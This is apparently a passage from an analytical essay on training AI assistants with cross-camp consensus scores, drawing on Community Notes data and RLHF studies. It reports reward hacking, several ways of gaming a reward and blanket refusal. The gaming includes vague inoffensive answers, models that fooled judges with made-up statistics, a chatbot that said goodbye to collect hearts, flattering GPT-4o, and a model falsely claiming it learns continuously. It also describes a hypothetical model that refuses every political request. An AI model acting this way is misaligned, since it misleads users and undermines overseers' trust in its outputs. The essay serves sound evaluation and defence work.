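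| Watching for a sudden fall in one side's published notes | The fall was from 20% to 1% in simulation | Someone has to label the notes independently, because the algorithm's own estimates of slant can be inaccurate |

The last defence is harder to use than it appears in the table, because so many good notes are never shown even without an attack. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. They suggest replacing the present filter with one that looks for raters who undervalue published notes, but they haven't tested it.

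Li and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures, including privacy-preserving proof that each account belongs to a different person. Such proof would stop one person from running five accounts, but it would not stop five friends from coordinating their ratings.

An AI developer can use a much stronger defence than any of these by deciding who rates what. X's volunteers can go looking for notes to block. If a developer assigns answers to raters at random, members of a small group will rarely rate the same answer. Ten saboteurs in a pool of 1,000 would supply about 1% of the ratings on any subject. They could still lower the scores slightly, but they couldn't concentrate their votes on answers where a few would decide the result. The developer would have to pay people, or persuade volunteers, to rate whatever they receive.

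### The answer nobody minds

Even if every rater is honest, the model can raise its score without giving better answers. Suppose a user asks whether crime rose last year. Answer Y gives the figures and says which crimes rose and which fell, and 70% of each camp approve of it. Answer V says that crime trends vary from place to place and that experts interpret them differently. V is true but almost useless, yet 72% of each camp approve of it, so it scores higher than Y.

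V beats Y under every bridging rule covered so far. V's mean, lowest-camp approval and simplified note intercept are all 0.72, against 0.70 for Y, and its product is 0.52 against 0.49. The camps share this error, so adding raters or balancing the camps better won't correct it.

Vague answers may do well because each specific claim gives some raters a reason to object. Suppose each claim puts off 5% of the remaining raters. An answer with seven claims keeps $0.95^7$, or 70%, of them, and an answer with one claim keeps 95%. Raters also mark down empty answers, so a model trained on approval would keep removing claims until removing another would lose as many raters as it gained. That point may come well before or well after the answer stops being useful.

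A gap of 0.02 has little effect under light training. With the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, perfect tuning multiplies the odds of V against Y by $e^{0.02/0.1}$, or 1.22. If the model gave the two equally often before tuning, it would give V 55% of the time afterwards. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises the factor to 7.4 and V's share to 88%. So blandness is mainly a danger when training optimizes a score strongly.

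Li and colleagues fear that AI-written notes will all end up with the same "optimally inoffensive" style. Language models already give very similar answers, and a consensus reward would probably make them even more alike, though nobody has measured by how much.

The more serious risk is that a model learns to write falsehoods that sound neutral and come with impressive evidence. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to become harder to spot as models get better at arguing for almost any claim.

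Bridging gives some protection against partisan falsehoods, but little against a false statistic about sleep or mortgage rates, which neither side has a special motive to check. If training penalizes only the errors that one camp would notice, the model's mistakes will tend to shift to subjects that nobody checks. This seems the most likely way for a consensus score to make a model look more trustworthy than it is, though it remains a prediction.

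A model can also choose easy topics, as DiResta's bot has done to protect its quota on X. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* traces what was then the most active account to a company that automatically posts notes on cryptocurrency scams. These notes are useful, and hardly anyone except the scammers objects to them. A chat assistant has to take the questions it is given, but it can choose which part to answer. Asked whether a city's housing policy raised rents, it could explain how statisticians measure rents, and raters from both camps might find that helpful. Asking raters whether the answer settles the question, as well as whether they found it helpful, should reduce this kind of evasion.

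### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, each with a true note intercept of 0.60, and a reward model predicts each intercept with a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring draft will appear to have an intercept of about 0.85, which is 0.25 too high. The overestimate is about 0.15 for 10 drafts and about 0.39 for 10,000.

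In this case, the top draft is only as good as the others, so choosing it does no harm but brings no improvement, even though its score is much higher. If the drafts differ in quality, some of the apparent gain is real, but the real gain shrinks as the drafts become more alike. When their true quality also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner looks 0.35 better than average, and half of that is real. When that standard deviation is only 0.03, the winner looks 0.26 better, of which 0.02 is real.

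Systematic errors in the reward model are more dangerous than random ones. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of prompts, but if the reward model overrates a confident tone by 0.1 on every prompt, reinforcement learning will make answers sound more confident. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the error multiplies the odds of a confident tone by 2.7. This is the start of over-optimisation, in which the score rises but quality stays the same, or falls because the confident answers are wrong more often.

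The remedy depends on whether the system wrongly predicts what raters would approve or the raters themselves approve of something false.

### Did training teach models to mislead?

The best-known experiment on the second gap is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages (about 5,000 tokens) and to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

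For questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programs, the team rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people checked it.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
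| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the experiments. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) highlights that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The trained models made up statistics, quoted selectively from the passage and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote.

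Before the training, the judges were wrong on 41–43% of the two-option questions, only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards they were wrong 48% of the time with one reward and 58.5% with the other, the second of which is worse than guessing. These results give no reason to think that judges from opposing camps would have done better, since a three-minute limit affects both sides.

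However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute the evidence that this happened in the study's experiments.

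The numbers in the table therefore deserve little weight. The original study no longer provides good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces the effect, let alone one that large, though one corrected experiment doesn't show that the effect is absent. The models are also very small by current standards, at 7 billion parameters each. A convincing test would need bug-free training, stronger models and judges from opposing camps.

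### Hearts and goodbyes

A study from Meta provides stronger evidence of a model exploiting a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They then tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on that prediction together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

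| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Users often give a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have a heart. The most heavily tuned model started to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

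The 28% increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, because only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart to begin with. Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 16%, but percentages of such a score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 is more informative. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer the original model's reply to the heavily tuned one's about 56 times in 100. This is a modest loss, and the estimate is based on another reward model's scores, not people's ratings.

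Users sent more hearts, so a developer who checked only for hearts would have counted the training as a success. The reward model predicted users' reactions well but, as the team acknowledge, was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Hearts are not a consensus score, and the study didn't compare opposing camps. But a warm goodbye probably pleases people on both sides, so bridging would be unlikely to penalise it.

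A politically balanced panel might also have liked the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and then withdrew in April 2025. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

### Defences against an exploiting model

A developer can check the reward model against fresh human ratings, which take little time to collect. Estimating average approval in a camp to within 3 points requires about 900 ratings from that camp, each on a different answer. Two camps would take 1,800 ratings, or 30 hours at a minute each, and the developer could repeat this after every round of training. The check would show whether the reward model has started to overestimate approval. It wouldn't catch V, or a falsehood that fools both camps, because real raters approve of those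 too.

Source checks deal with part of that problem. A program can search for a quotation in the cited document and catch invented evidence of the kind Wen's models produced. It won't catch a genuine quotation used selectively, or a causal claim that doesn't follow. X's own note-writer already checks screenshots of its sources, but its developers haven't published a test comparing results with and without the check. Checks also take time, fail when websites block automated access, and may teach the model to cite less if they apply only to answers with citations.

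A separate reward for accuracy addresses the cause of the problem. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was right. Correctness improved, and the models misled people much less often when they were wrong. This result is expected, but it comes from the same code that Chandna and colleagues criticised. The main limitation is that someone has to know the right answers, so the method only works for questions that experts can settle.

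The reward also shouldn't favor vague answers over informative ones. If it measures the share of claims that are true, Y scores 86% for getting six of seven right, while V makes almost no checkable claims and so can hardly be wrong. Penalizing only false statements would increase V's advantage. Rewarding the number of true claims would fix that but encourage padding. It would be better to list the facts a good answer needs and give credit for each one, though this requires writing a list for every prompt.

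Developers can add the rewards for approval and accuracy together or require a minimum accuracy. Suppose a persuasive falsehood has 90% approval and an accuracy of zero, while answer Y has 70% approval and an accuracy of 0.86. If the rewards are added and accuracy has a weight of 0.1, the falsehood scores 0.90 and Y scores 0.79. The falsehood scores higher until the weight reaches about 0.23. Rewarding only answers with an accuracy of at least 0.8 would rule out the falsehood, however much people like it. Han and colleagues added their rewards, but they suggest a similar condition for future work, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They haven't tried it, and a strict minimum wouldn't stop a falsehood that is wrongly scored as accurate.

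The case for the novelty bonus that Li and colleagues propose is weaker, since no experiment supports it yet. A bonus of 0.05 would put a strange answer with 68% approval ahead of both Y and V. The bonus could also reward invented facts, since they are novel too. Developers could get some of the same benefit more safely by asking for varied drafts and judging them only on quality.

AI critiques might help raters notice what they would otherwise miss. In the version Li and colleagues describe, one model challenges a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, and another defends it. The rater then decides which has the better case. This could be particularly useful on subjects where neither camp has a motive to look for errors. But Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic built from the same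 model as the writer may miss the same errors, and reading a debate takes longer than reading a note. If it raised the time per rating from one minute to three, the 30-hour check would take 90 hours.

Developers can also train less aggressively, with a larger drift penalty or a smaller weight on approval. Han and colleagues found this effective, and it needs no new data, but it reduces the improvement. Their moderate version gained 9.7% in hearts instead of 28%. They reported no visible exploitation in that version, but its replies contained "bye" nearly three times as often as the original's. They also kept answers from getting longer by checking beforehand that the reward model had little preference for length. A similar check for farewells would have been easy, but they would have had to anticipate the problem.

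## Testing whether agreement means accuracy

Training on a consensus score makes a model more accurate only if opposing camps agree on true statements more readily than on false ones. An early argument for trusting agreement comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who calculated in 1785 how often a jury would reach the right verdict by majority vote.

### The jury theorem

Suppose 11 raters judge whether a claim is true. Each is right 70% of the time, and one rater's mistakes have no connection with another's. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

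$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{11-k}\approx 0.92$$

So the group is right 92% of the time, though no member is right more than 70% of the time. With 101 such raters, the group is right more than 99.99% of the time. By the same theorem, grouping raters lowers accuracy when each is usually wrong. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, as may happen with a popular myth, 11 raters reach the right verdict about 25% of the time, and a bigger group does even worse.

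Real raters' mistakes are connected. Suppose raters are still right 70% of the time on average, but one question in five is about a story that a popular video got wrong. Each rater has a 30% chance of being right on those questions and an 80% chance on the rest. The majority of 11 raters is now right 81% of the time. Adding raters can't remove this shared error. The majority of a million would be right only 80% of the time, because it would be wrong on nearly all the questions about that story.

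Members of one camp tend to read the same sources, so ten approvals from that camp may be little better evidence of accuracy than one. An approval from the other camp adds more, because its members are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. This is the best theoretical case for bridging, but it holds only if the camps judge separately and honestly. Meta's Oversight Board pointed out in March 2026 that community notes depend on this assumption, and advised the company not to include countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks in the program.

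### What two camps let through

Bridging is stricter than a majority vote, since both camps have to approve. Take two kinds of claim that please camp A and annoy camp B. One kind is true but contested, and the other is false and partisan. In this invented example, A is readier to approve the true ones, and so is B, though B dislikes both:

| Claim | Chance A approves | Chance B approves | Chance both approve | Passed, out of 1,000 |
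|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but contested | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 180 |
| False and partisan | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 60 |

If writers propose 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, both camps would pass 240 of them, and 75% of those would be true. That is a higher share than either camp would achieve alone. A would pass 900 true claims and 600 false ones (60% true), and B would pass 200 true and 100 false (67% true).

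But the rule also rejects 820 of the 1,000 true claims (82%). Of the 1,760 claims it rejects in total, 47% are true, so a claim that fails to reach consensus is nearly as likely to be true as one picked at random from the original set.

Passing triples the odds that a claim is true, because true claims pass at a rate of 0.18 and false ones at 0.06. The accuracy of the claims that pass therefore depends on what people propose. If only a quarter of the proposed claims were true, the odds would rise from 1:3 to 1:1, and half of the claims that passed would be false.

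Multiplying the two chances assumes that the camps judge independently, given whether a claim is true. If the false claims that fool B are disguised well enough to always fool A too, 100 of them pass instead of 60, and only 64% of the claims that pass are true. The problem is worse with a falsehood that neither camp has reason to doubt. If each camp has an 80% chance of approving it, it passes 64% of the time, more than three times as often as the contested truth.

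If we add 1,000 true claims that hardly anyone disputes, each with a 90% chance of approval in either camp, 810 of them pass. The total that passes rises to 1,050, of which 990 (94%) are true. Someone who inspected only the claims that passed would call the system very accurate and miss the 820 contested but true claims that did not pass.

### Checking the notes that readers saw

The most widely cited evidence on the accuracy of Community Notes is an inspection of roughly this kind, which John Ayers and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. They checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from December 2022 to December 2023, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers, who worked with an infectious-disease physician and a virologist, agreed on 96% of their accuracy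 verdicts before they discussed the rest.

UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that reviewers judged 97.5% of a sample of 205 notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5%, or one note, inaccurate. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be nearly 3%, which would still be a good record.

The notes covered fairly easy subjects, though. Nimit Desai, one of the researchers, said they typically addressed "obvious misinformation". Conspiracy theories made up 37% of the sample, while the effectiveness of vaccines, which leaves more to argue about, made up only 5%. The sample probably also left out the notes that X never displayed. UC San Diego doesn't say so, but the team started from 45,783 notes on all subjects, which is very few for a whole year if it includes every proposed note.

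Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, cite this study as evidence that the system is accurate. The study is good evidence that the vaccine notes people saw were accurate. It can't show how many accurate vaccine notes they didn't see, or whether notes on immigration or elections are as accurate.

The original Birdwatch study is weaker evidence on accuracy than its language suggests. Wojcik and colleagues call a note "objectively informative" if people who see it agree less with the tweet's main claim. They didn't check the notes against an independent set of right answers, so a false but persuasive note would have counted as a success. The two survey waves they report also used only 38 and 46 notes. In a later experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post, but this result has the same limitation.

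Wojcik and colleagues also found that the notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim, but had no significant effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. The correlation between the two answers was 0.45 among people who saw no note and 0.29 among those who saw one. They speculate that people may accept that a specific fact is wrong and still call the tweet accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth. If so, a rater who calls a model's answer "accurate" may not be vouching for the facts in it, and it would be safer to ask about each claim.

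### Lay people against fact-checkers

A better test would compare ratings with an answer key for every item, not only the ones that pass. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Facebook gave them 207 articles that its systems had flagged for possible fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online each read only the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles. Half of these lay raters also saw each article's publisher. The team then averaged the ratings within small, politically balanced groups.

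With the publisher's name shown, there was an 86% chance that the average of 26 lay ratings would be higher for a true article than for one that wasn't true, compared with 50% for guessing. The lay raters also agreed with the fact-checkers about as well on political articles as on others.

The paper's other main comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, and the average of 22 lay ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the average of the three fact-checkers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average of three people is less noisy than one person and therefore easier to match. A fourth fact-checker as good as the first three would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. The lay groups did remarkably well for people who had read a headline and a few lines, but they probably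 didn't beat an expert.

The experiment supports political balance more than bridging. The team took a simple average over a balanced group, which gave each camp equal weight and no camp a veto. Unlike volunteers on X, Allen's raters couldn't choose what to rate. Every article also received a score, with no option to withhold one. Bridging might have produced a shorter list of articles rated true, with a smaller share of false ones, but these results don't show whether it would have.

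### The notes nobody saw

The largest study of the notes that X withholds is *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in 2026. It covers all 1.9 million notes proposed by March 2025. Among notes that called a post misleading, 12.0% got Helpful status, 2.8% got Not Helpful status and 85.2% never got a verdict. Of those that X didn't show, 97% had no consensus against them.

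Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the viewpoint factor, which Twitter developed on American data, is meaningful in other countries. They placed X accounts on a political map according to which members of parliament they followed, then checked whether an account's position predicted the sign of the viewpoint factor for notes on its posts. The average AUC across 13 countries was 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing, and ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a factor of one sign, and 95% of notes on posts by Democrats had the opposite sign. In Japan and Brazil, the factor also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

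This is a success for the algorithm, since it finds each country's main political division without being told about it. It also means that notes on that division have the most trouble getting through. The study compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes with Helpful status | All notes with Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
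| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation did far better, at 39%. The right-hand column includes the election notes, so the gap between elections and other subjects is somewhat larger than it looks. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), which analyses a year of X data, likewise concludes that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising subjects.

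But a low pass rate doesn't show that the rule is withholding true notes. Election notes may be worse, with more opinion and more unnecessary corrections. In the two-camp example, the pass rate would be 7% if 92% of the notes were partisan falsehoods, or if every note were true but B had only an 8% chance of approving each. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't check whether the withheld notes were true, so "undermoderate" in their title is a slightly stronger word than their data support.

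The share of accurate notes that X shows depends on how many of the unshown notes are accurate. Suppose X shows 12 of every 100 notes, and 97% of those are accurate. If half of the other 88 are also accurate, X is showing 21% of all the accurate notes, but if only one in ten of them is accurate, it is showing 57%.

In the study, American notes that cited professional fact-checkers reached Helpful status 21.3% of the time, significantly more often than the average note, which suggests that better sourcing helps a note pass. But nearly four in five of these notes never appeared. Some must have misused the source or answered a post that didn't need a note, but it seems unlikely that most did.

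Several people may also write accurate notes on the same post, and readers lose nothing if X shows only one. It is therefore better to count omissions by post, as in the 74% figure that Truong and colleagues cite and in NewsGuard's check of 189 posts with false claims about the midterms.

One of the posts NewsGuard checked treated a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The post went more than seven months without a note, although it was on record that a judge had ordered the extension because a new rule had confused voters about where to vote. NewsGuard's count doesn't separate posts where raters failed to agree on a note from posts where nobody wrote one. NewsGuard also chose the posts itself, so the 93% it found without a note isn't an estimate for all election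 falsehoods on X.

Mündges (2026) uses figures like these in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* to argue that the consensus rule lets partisans "hold facts hostage" and suppresses valid information that helps one side too much. He is arguing on behalf of professional fact-checkers, who want a role in the system. In the two-camp example, B's veto does block most of the true claims. But removing the veto would be a poor remedy on its own, because A would then pass 600 falsehoods instead of 60. Another check would have to replace it, and Mündges proposes that fact-checkers verify notes.

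The missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect, because X publishes all the notes, including those it doesn't show on posts. Researchers could draw a few hundred at random from the shown and unshown notes. They could then ask people to check each note against sources and judge whether the post needed one, without telling them which notes X had shown.

### How a model could learn silence

Withholding a note leaves a post unchanged, but giving a true statement a low score during training teaches an assistant to stop making it.

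Suppose a user asks about a contested fact. Stating it plainly wins the approval of 90% of camp A and 20% of camp B, and a vague reply wins 50% of each. Before training, the model states the fact 90% of the time. With a drift penalty of 0.1 and perfect tuning, the outcome depends heavily on the consensus rule:

| Rule | Score for the fact | Score for the vague reply | How often the tuned model states the fact |
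|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean (the simplified note intercept) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 94% |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.25 | 82% |
| Lowest camp | 0.20 | 0.50 | 31% |

The lowest-camp rule protects best against partisan answers, but it is also the most likely to teach the model to withhold facts. The product of the camps' approval rates looks much safer only because the penalty restrains the model. If the penalty were 0.01, the model would state the fact less than 1% of the time. The mean favours the fact here, but it wouldn't if 60% of each camp approved of the vague reply.

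More hopefully, the model might find a way to state the fact that more of B can accept, perhaps with a calmer tone or a source B trusts. If B's approval rose to 60%, the fact would beat the vague reply under all three rules. Training could therefore make a model more persuasive about contested truths, which is presumably what Li and colleagues hope for. Whether this happens will depend on how far wording can move the other camp. DiResta's experience with election notes, described in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, isn't encouraging.

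X's own AI note writer shows how omissions can get into training data. The model that decides which posts deserve a note learns from past posts, and Miller and colleagues label each one by whether any note on it reached Helpful status. A post where raters deadlocked over an accurate note is therefore labeled as not deserving one. Later filters removed most drafts, and across the four main feeds only 12–30% of posts with a draft ended up with a submitted note. Much of this filtering is sensible, since many posts need no note or too few people will see them. But Miller and colleagues do not report checking whether the discarded drafts were true, so it is unclear how many accurate corrections the filters removed.

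### Scoring errors and omissions separately

A test for an assistant has to count omissions as well as errors. The questions need known answers, and the lists of required facts suggested earlier for an accuracy reward can serve as the marking scheme. A grader who doesn't know which model wrote the answer marks each fact as right, wrong or left out.

One test question, based on a false midterm claim, could ask whether New York and California have made it illegal to ask voters for identification. The correct answer is that they have not. An answer that calls voter identification a controversial subject with rules that differ by state contains no false statement, but it leaves out the fact the user asked for.

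The following invented figures show how results might look for two models that differ only in the rule for combining ratings. Each of the 300 contested questions has one required fact.

| Model trained on | Right | Wrong | Left out | Share of stated facts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reward model | 225 | 60 | 15 | 79% |
| A consensus score | 135 | 15 | 150 | 90% |

The consensus model is clearly more accurate by the last column, but it answers only 45% of the questions correctly, against 75% for the other model. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and an omission scores zero, the total is $135-15c$ for the consensus model and $225-60c$ for the other. These are equal when $c$ is 2, so the consensus model scores higher only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one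 does good. That is probably true for medical advice but may not be for the date of an election result. Developers should choose $c$ before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick a value that favors their model.

The questions should include a set that nobody disputes. If the consensus model leaves out more facts there too, it has become vaguer in general, and disagreement between camps may not be the cause. Developers could choose the contested set by surveying both camps beforehand and keeping questions where the shares who know the right answer differ by, say, 30 percentage points. Half the answers should be unwelcome to one camp and half to the other. With about 300 contested questions per model, developers would detect a rise in omissions from 20% to 30% in four tests out of five.

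It would also help to ask each question in two forms, one open and one that allows only "yes" or "no". If a model answers the yes-or-no form correctly but omits the fact from its open answer, it has the knowledge but has learned to leave it out. If it gets both wrong, it lacks the knowledge, and changing the consensus rule is unlikely to fix that.

The hardest part of the test is building the answer key. It can't come from a panel that needs both camps to agree, because the key would omit the same contested truths as the score, and the test would miss those omissions. Official records such as statutes, court orders and vote counts are safer where they exist. Elsewhere, developers need several fact-checkers per question, but in a study by Allen and colleagues, all three fact-checkers put an article in the same category only 49% of the time. Keeping only the unanimous cases would make the test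 too easy. In that study, lay ratings separated true articles from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.90 where the fact-checkers were unanimous and at most 0.78 where they weren't. It is better to report results on disputed questions separately and give them less weight.

Developers can run a smaller version of this test before training. For each question, they write a true answer, a false one and an evasive one in a similar style, then score all three with the simulated jury. If the false answer often scores highest, training will add errors. If the evasive answer often scores highest, the model will probably learn to leave things out, and the developers can change the rule or add a reward for required facts while that is still easy.

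## Testing for bias and overconfidence

Bias and overconfidence need tests of their own, and developers testing for bias must first decide what equal treatment means. Anthropic, which tests its Claude models for political bias, concedes that nobody agrees on how to define or measure it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

### Three meanings of equal treatment

In one kind of test, which uses mirrored prompts, the tester asks for an essay in favour of gun control and another in favour of gun rights, then checks whether the model put as much effort into both. In another, the tester checks the model's factual claims and compares how often the mistakes favour each camp. Comparing error rates by topic is not enough, because a model could be wrong on one in ten questions about guns and one in ten about taxes, with every mistake favouring the same party. In a third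 kind, raters from each camp say whether they approve of the answers.

These three invented models show how the results can differ:

| Model | Mirrored requests treated alike | Wrong when the truth embarrasses camp A | Wrong when the truth embarrasses camp B | Approval in A | Approval in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98% | 5% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Q | 98% | 8% | 8% | 80% | 55% |
| R | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

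Model P writes equally good essays for both sides, and both camps approve of it equally, but its mistakes don't hurt camp B. Model Q's mistakes hurt both camps equally, yet camp B likes it much less than the other camp does, perhaps because it cites newspapers that B distrusts. Model R passes all three tests because it refuses every political request, which makes it useless for those requests. A test of bias therefore has to measure helpfulness as well.

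Equal approval from both camps is also the least independent of the three measures for a model trained on a consensus score, because the model is trained directly to win that approval. Mirrored prompts and error counts are better evidence that the model has improved in other ways. With about 200 questions of each kind, a test would detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 20% four times out of five.

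eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports that Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics and had AI models grade the answers for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Grok 4 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. These gaps are too small to show much about which model is fairest, because the scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4.

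OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* instead scores answers to realistic prompts on several axes of bias. This is closer to everyday use, but it is hard to tell from a single answer whether a model helps one side more than the other.

### A constitution chosen by consensus

The closest anyone has come to training a chat assistant on cross-group agreement is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They announced it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) and gave the details the following year. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model does part of the raters' job. The model chooses between two answers by applying a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", from a list called the constitution. Its choices supply the reward for training.

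Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative on age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily on race, which the recruiting company couldn't track. The researchers kept only people who already knew something about generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced a lot of spam. Participants used Polis, a consultation tool, to propose rules and vote on one another's, starting from 21 examples the researchers had written. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

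Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the groups' chances of agreeing, and kept those scoring at least 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. The team set the cut-off to keep the top 95 statements, because Anthropic's standard constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and not from any theory of how much agreement is enough. After merging and rewording the statements, they had 75 principles.

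*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule, a criticism that is only partly fair. A rule backed by everyone in the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would have had the support of nearly four in five voters, but its score of 0.40 would have been too low for it to be included. The criticism does hold for a minority that Polis didn't identify as a group, because its members' votes counted only individually.

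About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with the standard one. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. Proposals that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, both failed because the groups did not agree on them, so the constitution does not rank either above the other.

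The team then trained one model on each constitution. The comparison was unusually well controlled because everything else was identical, including the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts, the number of training steps and the random seed.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% right | 72.4% right |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% right | 85.2% right |
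| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | Less bias in all nine categories | |
| Match with the opinions of American political groups | 2–3 points lower for every group | |

Elo is a rating system from chess, and a gap of 22 means people would favour one model over the other about 53 times in 100. This small difference is hard to interpret because the paper calls the score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table.

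BBQ's questions can't be settled from the information given, so they test whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The drop in bias was largest for disability, which fits the public's rule about accessibility. Nine results in the same direction are encouraging, but they come from one training run per constitution, so another random seed might have given less consistent results.

Political lean did not change as the stereotype scores did. The two models leaned towards some political groups over others to the same degree. The public model matched every group slightly less well, and Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give political opinions.

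### Agreement on rules and agreement on answers

The participants agreed on rules but never rated the model's answers for agreement between groups. A language model decided what each rule required. This matters most for contested facts. Suppose 95% of each group agree that an AI should stick to facts. That rule scores 0.90 and easily passes. A plain statement about climate change, which 90% of one group and 20% of the other might agree with, would score 0.18. Training on the rule can therefore protect an answer that training on agreement about the answer itself would discourage.

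Some of the paper's examples fit this account. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution answered no and explained the evidence, while the standard model replied that it had no view on "controversial claims". On climate change, both models denied making judgements, but the public model added that the scientific consensus overwhelmingly supports it. The researchers chose the prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so these examples don't show how often the models differed.

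Training a model on a widely supported rule can also do harm. The public broadly agreed that AI should show that it learns from its mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to be learning continuously, while the standard model correctly answered that conversations didn't change it. Training on the rule had apparently taught the public model to make this false claim.

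Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may also agree on "be fair" while disagreeing about every application of it. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. Two of the public's rules concerned confidence, including one against giving information without being sure of it. The team asked the model whether it agreed with that rule, and it answered yes, but they did not test its calibration.

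### Training for symmetry

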